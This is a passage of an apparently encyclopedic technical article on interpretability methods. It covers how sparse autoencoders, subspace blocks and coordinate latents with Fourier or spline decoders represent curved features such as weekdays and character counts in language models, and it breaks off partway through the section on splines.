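# Sparse dictionary latents with a position on a curve

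## Directions, sparse autoencoders and curved features

A coordinate latent is a unit in a dictionary that researchers fit to the internal states of a neural network, usually a language model. It is inactive on most text and becomes active when one particular feature is present, such as a mention of a weekday. An ordinary dictionary unit then outputs a single number, the feature's strength. A coordinate latent also outputs a position on a circle, an interval or some other simple shape, so one unit could in principle cover every day from Monday to Sunday. The design belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a network does from its internal workings. Few researchers have tested exactly this design, and most of the relevant evidence comes from ordinary dictionaries or from direct measurements on language models.

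### Features as directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, the network holds an activation vector $x$ for each token, which is a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is often several thousand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also describes a separate vector for each token at each layer. The $d$ numbers are the coordinates of a point in $d$-dimensional space, where lengths, angles and directions have their usual meaning.

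Much work on language models starts from the linear representation hypothesis, under which each concept has its own direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

$$x \approx \sum_j \rho_j\, w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the fixed direction for concept $j$ and $\rho_j$ measures how far the concept applies to the input. "Is written in French" could be one such concept.

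Chris Olah distinguished two claims within the linear representation hypothesis in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that each feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly, meaning that when two features occur together their vectors add, and when a feature grows more intense its vector gets longer. Olah argued that interpretability work depends on the second claim and could adapt fairly easily if the first were false. Coordinate latents keep addition and scaling but do not restrict a feature to a single direction.

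A $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more features than that, which researchers call superposition, some directions must overlap, and a reading along one direction then picks up part of the others. Shi and colleagues work through a small case with three unit directions in a plane, at 120° to one another, so that the dot product of any two is $-\tfrac12$. If one feature is active with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and a decoder that sets negative numbers to zero recovers the feature exactly. If all three are active with strength 1, the vectors cancel, and no decoder can tell the result from an input with no features. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once.

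The overlap can be small. For $n$ unit directions in $d$ dimensions, some pair must have a dot product of at least $\sqrt{(n-d)/(d(n-1))}$ in absolute value. For three directions in a plane this bound is $\tfrac12$, so no arrangement has a smaller maximum overlap than the 120° one. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions the bound is about 0.016, although the maximum overlap in a trained network may be larger.

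### The standard sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows a trained network's feature directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates them from a large collection of activation vectors. It has an encoder, which turns $x$ into a list of strengths, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the usual form, which for the $k$-th unit, or latent, reads

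$$a_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_k \cdot x + c_k), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_k a_k\, d_k .$$

Here $e_k$ and $c_k$ are the latent's encoder weights and threshold, $d_k$ is its decoder direction, $b$ is an offset that all latents share, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The dictionary has many more latents than $x$ has numbers. Training adjusts all the weights to make

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(a)$$

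small. The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, which *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) writes in this general way, $S$ is the sum of the strengths or a count of the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much that costs. Some SAEs replace the penalty with a hard rule and keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token.

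The definition in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) requires every decoder direction to have length 1. Without that condition, and with a penalty on the sum of strengths, training could halve every strength and double every direction. This would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the sizes of the strengths would be meaningless.

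Each latent adds $a_k d_k$ to the reconstruction, with $a_k \ge 0$, so its contribution always lies on a ray, a half-line from the origin. Such a flat latent can represent how strongly a feature is present, which seems enough for "is written in French". Weekdays are harder to represent this way because Monday and Tuesday don't differ in amount. An SAE can still tile such a feature with many flat latents, each active on a short stretch of it.

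### When a feature needs more than one dimension

Two numbers that tend to appear together do not make a two-dimensional feature. They may be two ordinary features side by side. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition that separates the cases, and later work on curved features builds on it. They treat a feature as a function that maps some of the possible inputs, those on which it is active, to a short list of numbers. The feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, the list splits into two parts $u$ and $v$ that meet at least one of two conditions:

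1. The parts are independent: $p(u,v) = p(u)\,p(v)$. Engels and colleagues call this case separable and suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example.
2. The distribution is a mixture of two pieces that do not overlap, and in one of them $v$ is always zero: $p(u,v) = w\,p(u)\,\delta(v) + (1-w)\,p(u,v)$, where $\delta(v)$ puts all the probability at $v=0$ and $w$ lies between 0 and 1. The idea is to catch features that never occur together. Their example is the breed of a dog, with a separate axis for each breed.

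A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation and shift is irreducible.

Suppose a network represents the season by two numbers, with spring at $(1,0)$, summer at $(0,1)$, autumn at $(-1,0)$ and winter at $(0,-1)$, all equally common. One of the two numbers is always zero, so the feature is a mixture. If the axes are turned by 45°, both coordinates of every season become $\pm 0.71$. All four combinations of signs are equally likely, so the two numbers are independent and the feature is also separable. Four equally common, evenly spaced points on a circle therefore meet both conditions for being reducible.

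If there is a point for every moment of the year, the points fill the whole circle. Rotating the axes no longer helps, because a circle looks the same from every angle. If the first number is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or $-0.8$, so the two are not independent. A straight line meets a circle in at most two points, so no line contains a nonzero share of the probability. The mixture condition therefore fails too, which makes the full circle irreducible.

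Seven evenly spaced points on a circle, an idealised week, are an intermediate case. A line through any two of them holds two sevenths of the probability, so on a literal reading of the definition the week is a mixture. Engels and colleagues replaced the definition with two graded measures. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that one part of the feature gives about the other, over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to a single line, with "close" meaning within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the points' root-mean-square distance from that line. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, which they used for weekdays, the mixture index works out to 50% for the four seasons, 29% for the seven points and 22% for the full circle. By this measure the week is much nearer to a circle than to a set of separate features. Applying the two measures to clusters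 of flat latents from ordinary SAEs picked out circles of weekdays and months.

Engels and colleagues point out a weakness in their definition. It is purely statistical, so it describes how the points are spread but not whether the network uses them as one object. Olah raised a related doubt, that any multidimensional feature can probably be redescribed as a set of one-dimensional ones. Choosing between the descriptions is then partly a matter of which is more natural. He suggested looking for continuity. If a network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single feature with a continuous value. This looks like the more useful test for coordinate latents, because a position is of little use if nothing lies between the named values.

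### Intrinsic and surrounding dimension

Researchers often call a shape like the filled-in circle a manifold, meaning a curve or surface that looks flat up close. Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They observe that activation vectors seem to lie near curved, low-dimensional structures, but whether these structures meet the mathematical definition is an open question.

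A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to move along it. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because from any point on it one can only go clockwise or counter-clockwise (*Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, 2025). The surrounding dimension is that of the smallest flat space that contains the manifold. For a circle it is 2, because a circle does not fit on a line.

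The surrounding dimension can be much higher than that. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, tracks the number of characters in a line of text to break the line in the right place. They averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a curve whose only intrinsic dimension is the count, but the curve twists through a subspace of about six dimensions, which holds 95% of the variance. These measurements use the activation vectors themselves, not coordinate latents. A linear regression also predicts the count well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a good linear readout does not show that the counts lie on a straight line.

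Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single number takes up six dimensions because neighbouring counts must stay distinguishable. If 150 counts lay on a straight ray, far enough apart to survive noise, the longest vector would have to be enormous. A separate perpendicular direction for every count would waste dimensions. A curve that ripples through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with shorter vectors than the ray and fewer dimensions than the separate directions.

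Extra dimensions can move neighbouring points on a closed curve further apart without lengthening their vectors. If 150 points are spaced evenly round a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.042 apart. If the curve also goes round five times in two added dimensions while it goes round once in the first two, and every point is rescaled to stay at distance 1 from the origin, neighbours are 0.15 apart, more than three times as far. But the dot product between two points then no longer falls steadily as they move apart along the curve. It drops to about $-0.10$ when they are a tenth of the way round from each other, and rises to 0.65 at a fifth of the way. Gurnee and colleagues found such rebounds, which they call ringing, in the similarities between the averaged vectors for different counts. They also found ringing when they compressed the points of a toy circle from 150 dimensions into five.

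Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give another reason for the extra dimensions. Much of the computation between one layer and the next is linear. A linear map can read the value itself from an arc in a plane. If later layers also use the square or cube of the value, a linear map can recover those only if the curve bends through further dimensions. On either account, the smaller components of a curve may carry real information. Olah (2024) also warned that what looks like noise beyond the first few components may be essential to the geometry.

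### Sums of points on manifolds

The linear representation hypothesis describes an activation vector as a sum of a few points, each on its own ray. Bhalla and colleagues generalise this to an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i .$$

$S$ is the small set of features active on the input, $m_i$ is a point on the manifold $\mathcal{M}_i$ of feature $i$, and $f_i$ maps that point into activation space. Each manifold fits in a flat subspace of some dimension $k_i$, and superposition arises when the $k_i$ add up to more than $d$. Curved features use up dimensions faster than single directions do. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a thousand features that take six dimensions each are in superposition, while a thousand single directions would leave about three quarters of the dimensions free.

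If every $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a ray, meaning the set of points $a\,d_i$ with $a \ge 0$, the sum becomes $\sum_i a_i d_i$. This is the standard picture, and it is the SAE decoder without its offset $b$. Bhalla and colleagues use the mixture as a setting for proofs, and they say explicitly that they do not claim real networks satisfy it.

Their notation does not show how strength and position combine when the manifold is not a ray. Modell and colleagues separate the two by writing each active feature's contribution as $\rho\,\phi(z)$, where $\rho$ is a non-negative strength, $z$ is the feature's value (a hue, a year, a date), and $\phi$ maps each value to a vector of length 1. They assume that $\phi$ is continuous and maps different values to different vectors, so a circle of values becomes a closed loop and an interval becomes a curve with two ends. If $\phi$ is constant, the feature reduces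 to a flat latent. Olah had described the same geometry in 2024, with every point on the manifold lying on its own ray and the whole manifold contracting to zero as the strength falls. A circle and its scalings form a cone, and Engels and colleagues remark that their weekday and month features look like cones. When researchers call such a feature one-dimensional, they usually count the position and leave out the strength.

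A dictionary can come closer to representing a position on a curve while remaining linear. In the block-sparse featurizer, which *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) examines, each unit is a subspace latent that outputs several numbers $z_g$ and contributes $z_g D_g$, where the rows of $D_g$ span a small subspace. For a plain circle in a plane, this is equivalent to a strength and a position, since any two numbers can be rewritten as a radius and an angle. The equivalence fails for a curve that spans six dimensions, because the subspace latent has six free numbers and can produce any point in the subspace, on or off the curve.

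A coordinate latent has only two numbers to set, however many dimensions the curve occupies. It replaces the fixed direction $d_k$ of the standard SAE with a learned curve $g_k$, and contributes

$$a_k\, g_k(t_k), \qquad a_k \ge 0,$$

where $a_k$ is the strength and $t_k$ is the position on the latent's circle or interval.

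## How latents without a position represent a curve

Flat latents can rebuild a circle in two ways. A few latents can span the plane that contains it, so that every point is a mix of the same directions, or many latents can tile the circle, so that different ones are active at different places. SAEs trained on a real language model seem to fall in between, using many overlapping latents for each curve. Subspace latents and coordinate latents are two attempts to avoid this.

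### Spanning the plane or tiling the circle

A code for a unit circle centred on the origin needs at least three latents, because strengths cannot be negative, so two directions reach only the points in the wedge between them. The simplest choice is four latents, one each for right, left, up and down. Two of these latents then reconstruct the point at angle $\theta$ exactly, with strengths $|\cos\theta|$ and $|\sin\theta|$.

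The alternative is to space $n$ unit directions evenly round the circle and allow only one to be active at a time. Neighbouring directions are $2\pi/n$ apart, so no point is more than $\pi/n$ from the nearest one. For a point at angle $\varphi$ from the nearest direction, the best strength is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a perpendicular error of length $\sin\varphi$. The worst error is therefore $\sin(\pi/n)$. Averaging $\sin^2\varphi$ over the arc closest to one direction gives the share of the circle's variance that this code misses, which is $\tfrac12 - \sin(2\pi/n)/(4\pi/n)$.

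If two neighbouring latents may be active together, the reconstruction is exact for any number of latents $n \geq 3$. Then $n$ affects only the sum of the two strengths, which averages $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$ around the circle.

| Directions $n$ | Worst error, one active | Variance missed, one active | Average sum of strengths, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.707 | 18.2% | 1.273 |
| 8 | 0.383 | 5.0% | 1.055 |
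| 24 | 0.131 | 0.6% | 1.006 |

These figures are calculated for an ideal circle, not measured on trained latents, and they assume that the feature takes values all the way around the circle. A feature with only seven values needs only seven latents, one pointing at each value, and has no error, even though the calculation for a full circle gives $\sin(\pi/7) \approx 0.43$.

With one latent active, representing a circle with a worst-case error of 5% takes 63 directions. On a sphere in three dimensions, the same accuracy takes at least 1,600, because the directions have to cover a surface instead of a curve. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove more generally that for a feature that fills $d$ dimensions, with at most $k$ latents active per input, the number of directions needed for error $\varepsilon$ grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$.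 With one active latent, the exponent is 1 for the circle and 2 for the sphere. It falls to zero once $k$ reaches $d$.

### Why training favours tiles

Four flat latents are enough to represent a circle, but an SAE may use more if it has them. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained ReLU SAEs on points from a unit circle in the plane, with a penalty on the sum of the latents' strengths. As the dictionary grew from 4 to 8 to 24 latents, the decoder directions spread round the circle and each latent was active on a shorter arc. The total loss fell slightly each time, and it levelled off only after dozens of latents.

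The last column of the table suggests why. If the directions have length 1, the strengths in an exact reconstruction of a point at distance 1 from the origin must sum to at least 1. The sum is on average 27% above this minimum with four latents and less than 1% above it with 24. With $\lambda = 0.1$, which Michaud and colleagues used on similar shapes, going from four latents to 24 lowers the penalty from 0.127 to 0.101. This gain is small, but no other part of the loss increases to offset it. Adding more latents after that would lower the penalty very little, which fits the levelling-off.

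A penalty on the number of active latents favours tiles more strongly. With $\lambda = 0.1$ per active latent, the four-latent code has a loss of 0.2 per point, since two latents are active nearly everywhere. With eight tiles, one active at a time, the loss is 0.15 including reconstruction error, and with 24 tiles it is 0.106.

Dalili and Mahdavi turn the argument about the sum of strengths into a proof. They show that a continuous path leads from a true basis for the feature's subspace to a lower loss, so training would not settle on a compact code. In a toy test, they embedded a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions, added 5% noise and trained five types of SAE with 256 flat latents. They report that each shape ended up spread over tens to hundreds of nearly identical latents.

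Michaud and colleagues found an exception when they let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2. The loss stopped improving at about $2d$ latents for a shape in $d$ dimensions. They think the SAEs had learned one latent for each direction along each axis, as in the four-latent code above. They consider this case more realistic because real features vary in strength, and they call it probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling.

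A likely explanation is the encoder's threshold, which a ReLU latent needs in order to be active only on a short arc. Suppose the threshold makes a latent active within 15° of its direction for points at distance 1 from the origin. At distance 0.5 it is never active, and at distance 2 it is active within 61°, so a set of tiles that works at one strength fails at others. A Top-K encoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest readings, avoids this problem because doubling a point doubles all its readings and leaves their order unchanged. Michaud and colleagues used ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, which both have thresholds, so the exception may not extend to Top-K SAEs.

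### Latents taken from rarer features

If one circle takes 24 latents, other features have 20 fewer to use. Michaud and colleagues study this with a capacity model that they adapt from Ari Brill's work on neural scaling. They treat the SAE as a stock of $N$ latents to divide among features. Feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature when it has $n_i$ latents. If each latent belongs to one feature and different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, training amounts to minimising

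$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

For a feature with a single direction and a fixed strength of 1, the first latent cuts the loss from 1 to $\lambda$, and further latents do not reduce it any more. The best allocation then gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features, and a larger SAE also finds rarer ones.

Curved features change this if their loss keeps falling slowly. Michaud and colleagues assume $L_i(n) = n^{-\beta}$ for every feature and let the frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the optimum, one more latent must bring the same gain wherever it goes, so $p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is equal across features and

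$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

If $\beta < \alpha$, then $\gamma$ exceeds 1 and the most common features keep a fixed share of all latents, however large the dictionary gets. The number of features with at least one latent then grows only as $N^{1/\gamma}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, increasing $N$ tenfold increases this number about fivefold. If $\alpha < \beta$, this number grows in proportion to $N$.

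A single curved feature can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature had a slowly falling loss, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. It is unclear whether real features behave this way. Michaud and colleagues measured a slow fall in loss ($\beta \approx 0.05$) on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, with no variation in strength, and the loss had not levelled off after at least 10,000 latents. On a plain circle, the loss levels off after dozens. A dictionary with many circles would use dozens of latents on each, which is wasteful but far fewer than the simulated feature took up.

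The estimate of $\alpha$ is weaker. Michaud and colleagues plotted how often latents fire against their rank in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. They found slopes of $-0.57$ and $-0.74$ and inferred an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so taken literally, these slopes give a negative $\alpha$, which would rule out the harmful regime. Tiling also distorts firing rates, so the rates may not reflect the frequencies of the underlying features at all.

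They also looked for tiles directly. Fine tiles on a low-dimensional shape have nearly identical decoder directions, but few latents in the Gemma SAEs had a neighbour that close. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the one dictionary they examined further, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning they never fired on over 250 million tokens. This is evidence against very fine tiling but not against moderate tiling, since neighbours among 24 directions evenly spaced around a circle have a similarity of 0.966, and among 12 only 0.866.

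### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues built a test with known answers to see which kind of code SAEs learn. They used eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (a sheet rolled into a spiral), helices, flat disks and line segments. Each shape came in six variants, such as circles of six radii, for a total of 48 features. They centred each feature, rescaled it to the same average size, and placed it in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen features, plus a little noise. They trained Top-K SAEs with 512 flat latents on two million of these points, varying the number $K$ of active latents from 3 to 25.

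They distinguish three regimes:

- **Capture:** a fixed group of latents, no larger than the surrounding dimension of the shape, rebuilds every point on it. All of them are active together.
- **Shattering:** many latents divide the shape into patches, and moving along it switches one latent off and the next one on.
- **Dilution:** several latents are active at each point, the active group changes gradually along the shape, and the whole set is much larger than the surrounding dimension.

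In the synthetic data, low $K$ gave shattering, intermediate $K$ gave capture and high $K$ gave dilution, but where the middle regime falls depends on the measure. Bhalla and colleagues chose a few decoder directions for each shape and scored capture by $R^2$, the share of that shape's variance that those latents reconstruct. The score peaked near $K=4$. However, the average surrounding dimension of the eight shapes is 2.6, so a compact code for four of them should need ten or eleven active latents. A separate analysis of which latents fire together agrees better with that count, with the clearest groups at $K$ of about 8 to 16.

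The definition of capture also sets a requirement that latents with non-negative strengths cannot meet for a circle. A circle has surrounding dimension 2, so a compact group may contain only two latents, but a circle centred on the origin needs at least three. If an SAE had learned the perfect four-latent code, with a pair of opposite latents per axis, two of those latents would rebuild only half of the circle's variance, for an $R^2$ of 0.5. Some apparent failures of capture could therefore be a side effect of the definition. Most cannot be, because the four-latent code is only twice as large as the surrounding dimension, while Bhalla and colleagues say that a diluted group is often ten times larger.

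They next trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and examined features such as temperature, age and colour. The variance explained rose as they allowed more latents per feature, and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the dimension of the surrounding space. Individual latents responded to limited, overlapping ranges of values, which puts these SAEs in the dilution regime. A single latent therefore gives poor control over the feature. Even in the ideal case, increasing the activation of a tile 90° away by 1 moves a point on the unit circle 45° round and leaves its vector 41% too long.

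#### Grouping the latents afterwards

The curve may still be recoverable after training if one can find the latents that belong to it. Bhalla and colleagues record only whether each latent is active, as $s_i = \pm 1$, and fit an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to fire together, given the activity of all the others, and negative if they exclude each other. Captured shapes give positive couplings, shattered shapes give negative ones and diluted shapes give a mixture. Latents with strong couplings of either sign go into the same group. On the synthetic data, the groups matched the true features, and decoding through each group recovered the right shape.

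The results on Llama are more mixed. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on the three best latents for each of three features (colours, days and temperature). The Ising couplings and the probability that two latents fire together separated the features best. The cosine similarity of decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the weekday circle, did not separate them. Without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. But latents that respond to several things blur the couplings, and Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping "a workaround, not a solution".

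One result from Bhalla and colleagues suggests that the curves can still be found. SAEs of different types learned quite different latents, which agreed little when compared over random text. When the comparison was restricted to points on one curved feature, the codes agreed closely.

### Latents that output a subspace

A subspace latent makes the group part of the dictionary from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced the block-sparse featurizer, which is built from such latents. Its encoder is linear, and the numbers $z_g$ for a block may be negative. In the simplest version, the encoder keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest length $\|z_g\|$ and sets the others to zero, and the decoder adds up the contributions $z_g D_g$. Sparsity applies to the number of active blocks, so a point on a circle counts as one block whether it uses one axis or two.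 This removes the incentive to tile the circle.

Fel and colleagues ran a synthetic test based on the design of Bhalla and colleagues, with 128 features in 128 dimensions and four active in each data point. Half the features are line segments and half are curved shapes. The test matched each feature to the block whose firing best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the feature's variance that block reconstructed. Three versions of the featurizer reached average $R^2$ values between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with 0.99 for a method given the true subspaces and 0.53 for the SAE. The restriction to non-negative strengths does not explain the SAE's lower score, because this SAE had signed strengths and was scored using as many latents per feature as the feature's subspace has dimensions.

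Fel and colleagues then trained on DINOv3, an image model, and found that blocks of two to four dimensions describe the activation vectors in fewer bits than an SAE does, mostly because it takes fewer bits to identify the active units. Identifying 20 active blocks out of 10,000 takes about 205 bits, while identifying 60 active latents out of 30,000 takes about 620. When they allowed blocks of up to 16 dimensions, the average block used only about three.

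That evidence comes from images. Dalili and Mahdavi trained a similar design on two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, and report less feature splitting than in ordinary SAEs, with about half the training data. They also prove that the best solution for a feature under their loss is a single block of sufficient size, unique up to a rotation and the numbering of the blocks.

#### Blocks split features too

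Training does not always find that solution. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram repeated the synthetic test with 256 three-dimensional blocks, four of them active at a time. The average $R^2$ was 0.77 for the blocks and 0.36 for single latents of an SAE with the same number of parameters. The 0.36 is low partly because a single flat latent can explain at most a quarter of the variance of a centred circle, or half if its strength can be negative. An SAE whose latents they grouped after training is a fairer comparison, and it reached 0.60 or 0.65 depending on the grouping method. When they made some features occur together, the blocks stayed at 0.77 but the grouped SAE fell to 0.41 or 0.59, because the grouping methods rely on which latents fire together.

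The 0.77 is well below the figures from Fel and colleagues, who report each design at its best setting after a search. The search may account for part of the difference, and splitting may account for the rest. In ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, some features needed two blocks to reach an $R^2$ of 0.8, and the affected features varied from run to run. This happened in dictionaries with 128, 256 and 512 blocks. With eight active blocks instead of four, every feature was split. This sensitivity is a practical concern because nobody knows the right number of active blocks outside a synthetic test.

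The two blocks that share a feature do not behave like tiles. They cover nearly perpendicular parts of its subspace, so that neither contains the whole shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training and found that both blocks began to specialise on the same feature at about the same time, overlapped for a while and then moved apart. Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks in order of length and skips any block that overlaps too much with one already selected. Two blocks with overlapping subspaces can then no longer be active on the same input, which pushes each to rebuild the whole feature alone. If the overlap grows past a second threshold, the block that has been selected more often keeps the feature for good. With correlated features, the share of shapes that one block recovered well rose from 0.77 to 0.90. (This 0.77 is a share of shapes, and matches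 the average $R^2$ above only by coincidence.)

On DINOv3 and CLIP, another image model, they found that most features were split across several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. They did not report whether Tournament Top-K helps on these models.

### From a subspace to a position

Even a block that recovers its feature perfectly delivers a subspace, and the curve inside it is still to be found. The statistical argument behind the design makes this plain. Fel and colleagues assume that a feature is absent with probability $1-\pi$, and that if it is present, $z_g$ is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius $R$. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a fixed dictionary, the most probable code is then the one that minimises

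$$\tfrac12\,\|x - zD\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\!\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(B_R)\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{vol}(B_R)$ is the volume of the ball. The assumption separates presence from everything else, but it treats a point on the curve and a point far from it as equally plausible.

We cannot read a position directly from the numbers in $z_g$ either. Rotating or reflecting a block's axes and adjusting $D_g$ to match leaves every reconstruction unchanged, so the individual coordinates have no fixed meaning. Fel and colleagues therefore run a principal component analysis on each block's outputs after training and read the feature along the resulting axes. This does not fix the axes for a plain circle, because the variance is the same in every direction of the plane. The angle's zero and direction of rotation are therefore arbitrary,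 as they are for the equivalent one-harmonic coordinate latent.

Curves with more harmonics show the difference better. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, single neurons and SAE latents each respond to curved lines in a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues found one 16-dimensional block that was active for all orientations. Over one full turn of orientation, the first harmonic held 59% of the variance of the block's output, the second 18% and the third 12%. In a control with matched noise, the second and third harmonics held only 0.04% each. This is good evidence that a network can bend a circular feature through at least six dimensions, but the researchers could see the harmonics only because they had drawn the test images and knew each orientation. For a feature without labels, they would have to fit a curve to the block's outputs.

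A block also doesn't indicate whether its outputs form one feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram found single three-dimensional blocks that represented up to three unrelated line segments. They tried mixing one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks so that each feature could be represented by a block of matching size, but features ended up in blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there.

Dooms and Gauderis (2025) proposed bilinear autoencoders, whose latents are instead quadratic functions of the activation vector. Their main result is that such functions can decompose a network's activations and still be analyzed algebraically. A quadratic function can measure the squared length of the part of $x$ that lies in a given plane, so one latent can respond to an entire circle. The latent has the same value at every point of the circle, so something else again has to give the position.

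## The decoder that turns strength and position into a vector

A subspace latent leaves the curve for someone to fit afterwards. A coordinate latent has the curve in its decoder, so training fits it along with the rest of the dictionary. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_k a_k\, g_k(t_k), \qquad g_k(t) = \Phi_k(t)\, B_k .$$

As in an ordinary SAE, $b$ is an offset that all latents share, and nearly all the strengths $a_k$ are zero on any one token. $\Phi_k(t)$ is a row vector containing the values of $M_k$ basis functions at position $t$. The designer picks these functions before training, and they stay fixed. $B_k$ is an $M_k \times d$ matrix whose entries are all learned. Each row of $B_k$ is a vector in activation space, and $\Phi_k(t)$ gives the amount of each row to add at position $t$. As $t$ changes, these amounts change, and $g_k(t)$ moves along a curve.

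The source code of gam, a statistical fitting library, defines its latents by the same formula, apart from the shared offset. If the only basis function is the constant 1, then $B_k$ has a single row, the position has no effect, and the latent is an ordinary flat latent. One dictionary can therefore hold both curved and flat latents, and a later version of gam has a module that splits a fitted dictionary into curved and linear parts.

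A coordinate latent has $M_k d$ decoder parameters, and the whole decoder has $d\,(1 + \sum_k M_k)$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and seven basis functions, one coordinate latent has 28,672 parameters, as many as seven flat latents. Covering a circle with 24 flat latents takes more than three times as many. If the curve lies in only $r$ dimensions, the designer can factor $B_k$ into an $M_k \times r$ matrix and an $r \times d$ matrix, which together have $r(M_k + d)$ parameters. Factoring saves little for seven functions in six dimensions but a lot for the larger bases that a torus needs.

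### A Fourier basis for a circle

The usual basis for a circle consists of a constant and $H$ harmonics. A harmonic is a sine and cosine pair that completes a whole number of cycles as the position goes once round:

$$\Phi(t) = [\,1,\ \sin 2\pi t,\ \cos 2\pi t,\ \dots,\ \sin 2\pi H t,\ \cos 2\pi H t\,].$$

This makes $2H+1$ functions. If $c$, $u_h$ and $v_h$ stand for the rows of $B$, the curve is

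$$g(t) = c + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(\sin(2\pi h t)\, u_h + \cos(2\pi h t)\, v_h\big).$$

Here $t$ is a fraction of one turn, so 0 and 1 are the same position. gam uses this convention. It also has a smaller basis with only $\cos t$ and $\sin t$, where $t$ is an angle in radians.

The first harmonic traces an ellipse in the plane of $u_1$ and $v_1$, or a circle if the two are perpendicular and equally long. The second harmonic goes twice round an ellipse in its own plane, and so on. The constant $c$ moves the whole curve away from the origin. Every basis function and its slope return to their starting values after one turn, so the curve closes smoothly for any $B$.

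Biologists use the same construction to place cells on a cycle of gene activity. In *Coupling cellular trajectories and RNA kinetics on continuous expression manifolds with ManifoldVelo*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) give each cell a position between 0 and 1. In one version of their decoder, a learned linear map turns two harmonics of this position into RNA levels, for 391 genes in one dataset, and an exponential keeps the levels positive. For cycles with several peaks, they switched to a small neural network that takes the first harmonic as input. Both versions give the same RNA levels at positions 0 and 1, so the curve closes.

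Their simulations give some idea of when a Fourier curve is enough. On a smooth cycle, the earlier method VeloCycle used two harmonics and misplaced cells by 0.41% of a cycle on average, against 1.35% for the neural decoder. On a cycle with several peaks, VeloCycle used six harmonics and its error was 18%, against 0.64% for the neural decoder. The two methods differ in much more than their decoders, and each figure comes from a single run, so the results are only weak evidence that a few harmonics are too stiff for complicated curves.

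### Splines for an interval

An interval has two ends that need not meet, so a Fourier basis is an awkward fit. A cubic spline is a chain of cubic polynomials that join smoothly. If the designer divides the interval into $K$ equal pieces and lets $s$ run from 0 to 1 along one piece, four basis functions are nonzero there:

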